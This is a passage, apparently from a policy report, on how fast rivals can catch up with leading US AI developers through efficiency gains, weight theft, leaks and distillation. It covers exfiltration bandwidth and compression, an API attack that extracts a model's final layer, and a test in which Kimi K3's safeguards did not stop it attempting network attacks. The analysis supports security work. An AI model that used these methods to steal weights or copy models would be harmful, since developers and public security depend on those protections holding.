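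The 60-fold result is fragile. At different levels of capability, Scher's trend lines gave yearly gains from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, with a weighted average of about 60 and a median of 16. A critic objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method exaggerates the gains, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, and predicted a gain of about 13-fold over the following year.

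Comparing two individual models avoids the averaging. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year. But this is only one pair of models, and Scher chose them because both were unusually efficient. For followers, a gain of 10- to 20-fold a year looks more plausible than 3-fold or 60-fold.

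### Who gets the savings

A tenfold efficiency gain every year for six years would amount to a millionfold gain. Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain that large between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, since the two models are built in broadly similar ways. Better data explains part of the gain. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay for specialised material and use existing models to generate more text.

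The rest may depend on how much compute a developer already has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained many small models and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was about sixfold for a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold for one thirty times larger.

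Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to training runs of the size used in 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so developers with plenty of compute have benefited more than those with little.

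The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the conclusion is about training runs 100,000 times larger. The finding also matters less for the rivals in the American dispute than for universities and start-ups. Scher cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. A developer that can train at that size should already get most of the transformer's benefit.

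### How long a fixed capability stays out of reach

Suppose a rival has one-hundredth of the compute a holder needed to reach some capability. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year and the rival's compute stays the same, the rival reaches that capability after ln(100)/ln(*g*) years. The wait is 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2.6 years if it is 6 and 1.1 years if it is 60. The table also gives the wait for other shares of compute.

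| Rival's share of the compute first needed | 3-fold | 6-fold | 20-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One-fifth | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One-fifteenth | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A control that withholds 80 per cent of a rival's compute delays it by a year and a half if methods improve threefold a year, and by about six months if they improve twentyfold (second row). The delay is shorter if the rival's stock of chips grows. A rival that doubles its compute every year while methods improve threefold catches up as fast as one whose compute is fixed while methods improve sixfold.

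Delaying a rival for long requires a very large gap in compute. Usage meters for verifying a treaty would need at least five and a half years. To keep a fixed capability out of a rival's reach for that long, a holder would have to limit the rival to about 1/420 of the compute the capability first required if the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, and to 1/19,000 if it falls by a factor of six.

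In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sees the same problem with any rule that bans training runs above a certain size. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and in the extreme case a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He concludes that holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well as on chips. Research restrictions would be much harder to verify, because inspectors can count the machines in a data centre but would have to interview researchers to find out what they know.

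### Why the leader can stay ahead

The holder can make the same savings. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces the path from money to results in two steps. The price of chips determines how many operations a given sum buys, and the methods used determine how much performance those operations produce. An improvement in either step has two simultaneous effects.

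- **Access effect:** reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, and this helps the developers with the largest budgets to reach levels that nobody has reached before.

Suppose a holder has 100 units of compute, a rival has one, and better methods let both do six times as much with each unit every year. After three years, the rival can do what would have taken 216 units at the start, which is more than the holder could do then. But the holder can now do what would have taken 21,600, so the rival is still a hundred times behind.

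The holder can also pull further ahead by buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Export controls are meant to stop a rival from adding chips, but the rival could still make progress with the chips it has. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods would add about 0.3 points a year even if compute stayed the same. A rival with no new chips might therefore improve at a little over half the leaders' pace.

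The value of a lasting relative lead depends on how the model is used. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement has little value. When the leader reaches such a ceiling, everyone else catches up. In a direct contest, such as trading shares or arguing a lawsuit, a slightly better model can keep winning even as its competitors improve.

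A relative lead is useful in cyber defence, because a government with stronger models can use them to find and repair software flaws before an attacker with older models exploits them. It may be useless against a biological weapon, because a better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to design. A holder that wants to keep everyone else from gaining the ability to design such weapons can rely only on the delays in the table above.

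### Keeping methods secret

The holder's position would be stronger if rivals could not learn its methods. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think discoveries at the leading companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another team makes the same discovery.

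The value of keeping methods secret depends on how fast methods improve. A company whose methods stay six months ahead of everyone else's gets 1.7 times as much from the same compute if methods become three times as efficient each year, and 2.4 times as much if they become six times as efficient. A rival with two and a half times as many chips could make up for either lead. At the sixfold rate, a company would need to stay a year and a half ahead in methods to match a rival with fifteen times as many chips.

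Methods have not stayed secret for that long when outsiders could see the results. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model that reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek came close to its performance within months while apparently using less training compute. Epoch AI thinks fast progress in methods makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek trained partly on other models' answers. Rivals do not always need to know how a leader did something, because they can narrow their own search once they see that it worked.

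### When running a model uses the chips

All these estimates concern training. Barnett notes that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. A chip shortage therefore does little to stop a rival from using a model once or twice, but limits how often the rival can use it.

The prices of hacking tests show the difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost about $85 with either of two models from the American company Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost any government or criminal gang could afford one attempt. A million attempts with the American models would cost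 $85 million, and the attacker would also need to find enough chips to run them.

Reasoning tightens this limit. A model often answers better when it thinks longer, so a developer can improve an existing model's answers by using more compute on each one. Reasoning models look efficient in the estimates above because those estimates count only training compute. If reasoning makes each answer ten times as long, the same chips can serve roughly a tenth as many requests. A rival short of chips must then choose between serving its customers and training its next model. This limit also weakens with time, though apparently more slowly. Scher cites research finding that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about threefold a year.

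Chip stockpiles could matter most if AI systems take over AI research. A holder with fifteen times as many chips could run about fifteen times as many automated researchers and test their ideas in larger experiments. Barnett worries that automated researchers could improve methods quickly without any large training runs. Epoch AI thinks a runaway acceleration is possible but less likely than not, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones and researchers need a lot of compute to find out which. If Epoch AI is right, the developer with the most chips would discover the most, but its lead would grow only if it could keep those discoveries to itself.

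### Measured lags

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so comparing them with closed American models gives a rough measure of how far China trails. Researchers take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI measures the gap with an index built by the same method as the scale of Ho and colleagues. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison found a gap of three months and 7 points, so the gap has not been shrinking on this measure.

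For hacking, AISI found lags of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI warns that the network results are weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

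The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine sets of problems in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives lags of six to seven months in hacking, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs.

| Measured by | Test | Lag |
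|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| CAISI | five fields, DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |

These lags are shorter than the difference in compute suggests. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at least 26 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve three- to sixfold a year, a rival with the same methods and 1/26 of the compute should trail by about a year. Either Chinese developers get more out of each operation than the leaders do, partly by training on answers from the leaders' models, or the tests make the gap look smaller than it is.

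### The Kimi K3 assessment

The most detailed official comparison is of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability and published their results a week later in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

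In the first test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working attack. The test includes 41 flaws, and a model earns partial credit for each stage it completes. The second test, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps from first entry to full control.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
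|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | significantly higher |
| Attacks that could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 | | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the hardest part of the work, Kimi K3 never succeeds, while the best American models succeed about half the time. Yet AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

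The comparison has several weaknesses. Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the end. AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so ordinary customers cannot get the same results from them.

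Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) mention some of these limits in *Sovereign by necessity?* and judge that the gap is real but narrowing. The assessment supports the claim that there is a gap, but it cannot show whether the gap is narrowing, because it compares the models at a single date. The evidence of narrowing comes mainly from AISI's earlier tests of other models.

### Why the true gap may be larger or smaller

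The tests probably understate how far rivals trail, because developers can prepare for a public test and its questions may end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI used two tests that developers could not have seen, and it estimated a lag of eight months, twice Epoch AI's average. However, CAISI tested one model, while Epoch AI followed the best open-weight model at each date.

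A lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the rival's present level, which can be much shorter than the time the rival will need to reach theirs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and nobody knew how long it would take to close the nine-point gap. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Such a jump does not affect the measured lag until open-weight models come close to matching it, or fail to for long enough that the lag grows.

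Other errors make rivals look weaker than they are. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service lowers the score. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Chinese developers may also keep their strongest models private, as American companies do.

The best American model is the wrong comparison for some purposes, such as judging how much help an attacker could get from AI. The public versions of the American models have safeguards meant to make them refuse. Kimi K3 is less capable, but it attempted everything the testers asked, and anyone with enough chips can now run it themselves, so its developer cannot cut them off.

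## How model weights get out: theft, leaks and deliberate release

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but the developers of the best American models keep theirs secret, so a rival can get them only through theft or a leak. A thief avoids the cost of training, which is the most expensive step. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per 750 words.

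### Where the weights are

A model exists in many copies before any customer uses it. Barnett points out that developers usually train with many copies of the weights on different machines and save numerous checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model).

RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: the training system, the research environment where staff modify trained models, internal use, the public service that customers use over the internet, and outside sites where another organisation runs the model and the developer controls neither the building nor the staff.

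Serving customers requires many copies of the weights, because each group of chips that answers requests needs the full set in its memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s and in practice perhaps 16. A developer that used 100,000 H100s to serve customers would have about 6,000 working copies. Encryption protects a file on a disk, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the next step should be confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. In mid-2024 RAND judged that confidential computing was not yet ready for commercial use.

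Customers see only the model's answers, but some employees can access the weights themselves. Several experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts this group to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this was unnecessary or impossible. Developers can partly solve the problem with software that lets researchers experiment on the weights but not copy them. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected developers to confine them to data centres. RAND asks for this at the second-lowest of its five security levels.

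### Attacks and security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and compiled 38 methods of attack in nine classes. Four classes cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the system that checks logins, and finding a copy of the weights or an entrance that this system does not protect. The other five are physical entry, eavesdropping and similar access to networks, tampering with suppliers, bribing or pressuring people, and attacks specific to AI.

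Strong protection against one class of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. If an attacker had an independent 5 per cent chance of success with each of the nine classes, the chance that at least one worked would be 37 per cent. Blocking one class completely would only lower that to 34 per cent.

RAND's security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

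| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
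| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how much effort it puts into an operation. The most capable states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but they can put the effort that level 5 is meant to withstand into only a handful. A developer may therefore need better security simply because its model has become more valuable to a foreign government.

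RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Level 5 also conflicts with selling a model's answers. It keeps the weights on an isolated network except for production use, which is what customers pay for. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority.

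Developers have published little that would let outsiders place them on this scale. The speaker in *Security* gave her own estimate because, she said, this was "not publicly stated anywhere". RAND found in 2024 that companies' voluntary safety frameworks promised security in proportion to a model's risk, but did not yet include concrete plans for it. RAND wrote in a later study that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels, but this was a guess, and the study was about protecting research methods, not weights. A holder whose rival is the Chinese government should therefore not assume that its weights would be safe from a determined attempt to steal them.

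### How long a terabyte takes to copy

RAND expects the large size of leading models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. How long a file that size takes to send depends on the speed of the connection.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
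| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Data centre networks are usually so fast that a model's size gives almost no protection against theft. Size helps only if the developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND includes such limits at level 4 and calls for hardware to enforce them, because an intruder who controlled the software could remove a software limit.

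A limit on outgoing data is practical because text takes up little space. A thousand customers who each receive 50 tokens (word fragments of about four bytes) a second need 1.6 megabits a second in total. If the developer limited the machines serving them to 2 megabits a second, a thief using only the spare capacity would need about 230 days to send out a terabyte. Using the whole connection would cut this to 46 days, but the customers would stop getting answers.

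The limit has to be close to the weights. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text, so a terabyte stolen over a month would add less than 1 per cent to the company's traffic. The developer also has to watch the total across its sites, because a hundred groups of machines each sending 1 megabit a second could together send a terabyte in 22 hours.

Such limits make other work harder, because pictures and video need far more capacity than text and researchers often want to move checkpoints between data centres. RAND reports a heated debate among experts. Some called the limits extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work.

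Slowing a thief helps most if someone notices the theft before it is complete. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, so 93 days may not be long enough. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 paper that Barnett cites, warns that a thief could also shrink the file. Compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut the 93 days to about 23. The limits also don't stop someone who can carry out a disk.

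Slowing a theft lowers its value even if the theft is never detected. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a thief who takes three months to copy a new model loses much of the advantage it would have given.

### What people are known to have taken

In the best-known loss of model weights, someone put Meta's language model LLaMA on the internet in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. Good security at Meta's own data centres could not have protected the copies it had already sent out. RAND calls LLaMA one of the most capable models of its time and says the leak was irreversible. RAND also lists a second, arguable case, in which the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked.

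Other cases involve trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that the files ran to more than 2,000 pages. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, they described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The article does not mention model weights. In December 2023, while still employed at Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China and was telling people that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

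A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. A judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as saying prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Such a short sentence is unlikely to deter someone who expects to build a company on what he steals.

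The most recent case is still only an accusation. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over an encrypted audio recorder that staff found behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room. A court has ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

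A recorder can pick up the methods used to train a model, but not a terabyte of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey a valuable technique. It mainly recommends compartmentalisation, so that each employee knows only the parts of the research that the job requires. Stricter versions could involve isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. Compartmentalisation would probably also slow the discoveries that the developer needs to stay ahead, because researchers could not talk freely to one another.

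Stolen methods may help a rival for longer than stolen weights. The weights provide one model, which becomes outdated. A method that doubles efficiency lets the rival get twice as much from every chip it owns, and it works for the next model too. The method is more useful to a rival with few chips, and the weights to one that wants a particular capability immediately.

### What the lack of known thefts shows

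Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer's own systems. This is good evidence that no thief has stolen and published such weights, because thousands of people would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no government has stolen them, because governments have strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret.

The lack of public reports is probably only weak evidence that no foreign state has stolen a leading model. If someone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that such a theft has happened, and a 10 per cent chance that the public would have heard about it, hearing nothing should lower the first figure only to 28 per cent. If the chance of the public hearing were 80 per cent, it should fall to 8 per cent. RAND's interviews suggest that the first case is closer to the truth. Many of the national security experts it interviewed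 said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

A company that is hacked may also keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed the company's products and technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but the public only learnt of it from press reports the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual. A company that had its weights stolen would have stronger reasons to tell the authorities, but it would also have more to lose by telling its investors.

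The performance of Chinese models is some evidence that Chinese companies are not selling access to stolen American weights. A stolen model should match the original, yet the best Chinese models that outsiders have tested trail by months. An intelligence agency could still be running a stolen model for its own hackers. The gap also doesn't show that security is good, since rivals who can download a slightly weaker model for free have less reason to risk stealing a better one.

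### Why developers publish weights

Publishing a model's weights makes sense for a company that earns its money from something the model helps it sell. Nvidia is the clearest case, since everyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving a model away and takes some from its competitors. A smaller developer such as Mistral can use a free model to attract customers who will later pay for a better model or for help running the free one.

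Chinese developers have further reasons to publish their weights. They are short of chips, and publishing lets foreign hosting companies supply the computing power. A European bank that would not send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Publishing also brings in outside programmers, who find faults and adapt the model to other hardware, possibly including Huawei's.

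These commercial explanations fit the companies' positions and help to explain who publishes and when, though the companies may have other motives. Suppose a developer in fifth place earns $50 million a year from selling access to its model and would gain $80 million in other business by giving the model away. It should publish, until it takes the lead and access sales grow to, say, $10 billion. OpenAI's growing secrecy between GPT-2 and GPT-4 fits this pattern. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the lead in open models has passed from Meta to Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. If one of those companies overtook the American leaders, it would have the same reason to stop publishing its weights.

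Persuading most developers to keep their weights closed won't stop the weights from spreading, because a single developer that publishes can supply the whole world at almost no cost per download. An ally that stops cooperating on chip controls can supply only the chips its factories produce. If ten developers have reached a given level of capability and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing within a year, the chance that the level stays closed for that year is 35 per cent. With two developers, it is 81 per cent.

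The first release of a good model's weights also makes a second release more likely. Once a good model is free, developers with models at the same level can charge little more than the cost of running them, so they lose less by publishing their own weights. Only more capable models then remain exclusive. Punishing the publisher may discourage its next release, but it does not make the published model exclusive again.

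### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security used the AI Diffusion Rule to put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that the agency also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, to extend its jurisdiction to some models made abroad. Another provision warned American cloud companies that if they train a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and hand over the weights, the weights may soon leave the country.

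The control would have worked mainly on companies willing to obey it. A developer that serves foreign customers from foreign data centres has to send the weights there, and the government could have made good security a condition of the licence. Only a few companies train such models, so officials would have had far fewer exporters to supervise than in the chip trade. But licensing would have done little to stop thieves, who can send weights abroad electronically without a customs check. The rule also covered only closed weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send its model to one foreign customer could apparently have published it for everyone without one.

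Companies were due to start complying with parts of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The weights control stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it and the related foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight. The control therefore offers no evidence on whether licensing can keep weights in the country. The US government has not given up on controlling access to models. In June 2026, it ordered one developer to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models.

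### Why release is hard to undo

A government that regrets chip sales can stop further shipments, refuse repairs and wait for the chips already sold to wear out. Model weights do not wear out, and every copy works as well as the original. Barnett argues that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm, help to build another model that could, or do either after modification.

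If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might be able to intervene before the weights spread further, but they would have trouble confirming that nobody in the group had made another copy. A developer that had never released its model would also have trouble proving to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy, because training creates so many. Tamper-proof logs would not prove it, since a developer might extract the weights from its own hardware in a way the logs don't record. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so he prefers rules that prevent the training of such models.

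His warning matters most to a government that wants to keep a particular capability from everyone else. Unlike a company that has lost its commercial lead, such a government cannot recover by training a better model.

After a model's weights are released, the only physical control left is over the chips that run it. Sixteen H100s, enough to hold a terabyte of weights, would cost about $560,000 at $35,000 each, which many companies and universities could afford. To contain a dangerous model, inspectors would therefore have to find and monitor clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

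## Copying a model through its answers

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still pay to ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation. Securing the weights file does not prevent this, because the rival does not need the file.

### Teacher and student

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in 2015 as a way to make a smaller model from a larger one. Suppose a large "teacher" model gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of showing a dog, 9.9 per cent a wolf and 0.1 per cent a car. The developer trains a small "student" model to give the same percentages by minimising −Σ *p* ln *q* over the possible answers, where *p* is the teacher's probability for an answer and *q* is the student's. The student learns more from the percentages than from the bare label "dog", because they show that dogs look more like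 wolves than like cars.

Commercial language models usually return only text. Someone copying a model therefore sends it many prompts, records the answers, and trains another model to predict each answer from its prompt. *DistillGuard* (2026) gives Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM as early examples of small open models that gained substantial abilities this way. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do the same, so the dispute is about copying without permission.

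CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a student model. The copier can have the stronger model write new problems and solutions, write out its reasoning, or remove errors from existing training data. The stronger model can also grade the student's attempts at problems, which matters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the attempts that score well.

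The student has different weights from the teacher and may be a different size. Recovering the teacher's weights is much harder, but Nicholas Carlini and colleagues partly managed it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, perhaps 2,048 of them, by a matrix to get a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Because all those scores depend on so few numbers, someone who collects the scores for enough prompts can use linear algebra to find the length of the list and reconstruct the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

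"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack also found the length of the list of numbers that GPT-3.5 Turbo feeds into its last layer, and the paper estimates that extracting that whole layer would cost under $2,000. The method needed an interface that showed customers token probabilities and let them adjust the tokens' scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The last layer is useless without the layers before it, so distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, is the more serious threat to a company that holds model weights.

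### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of getting access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the exchanges to these developers through internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and observations by other companies.

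DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers against a list of criteria, and write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI had written to the House Select Committee on China eleven days earlier. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter as saying that Chinese developers now combine generated data, data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI also said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin behind third-party services. It adds that OpenAI's attempts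 to block the practice had not ended it.

In April, the House Select Committee on China published *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), which lists "industrial-scale fraud" against American AI developers among its findings. But the four bills it recommends concern chips, chipmaking machines and remote computing. A separate bill would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously that month, and the White House science office issued a memorandum on the subject the next day.

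The alleged volumes then rose sharply. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September Anthropic reported 151 million for May to July, according to ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data.

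Three US security agencies endorsed the accusations that month and extended them to six companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and says the Chinese government probably knows about it. At least one detail looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

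DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published Anthropic's charges in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba did not immediately answer the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China has rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics point out that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission.

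SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the exchange counts. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the logs, and both would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. But it seems unlikely that they invented fraudulent accounts for three companies, and the agencies presumably have their own evidence. The evidence that large-scale copying took place is much stronger than the evidence that Chinese AI depends on it.

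### What the answers cost and what they add

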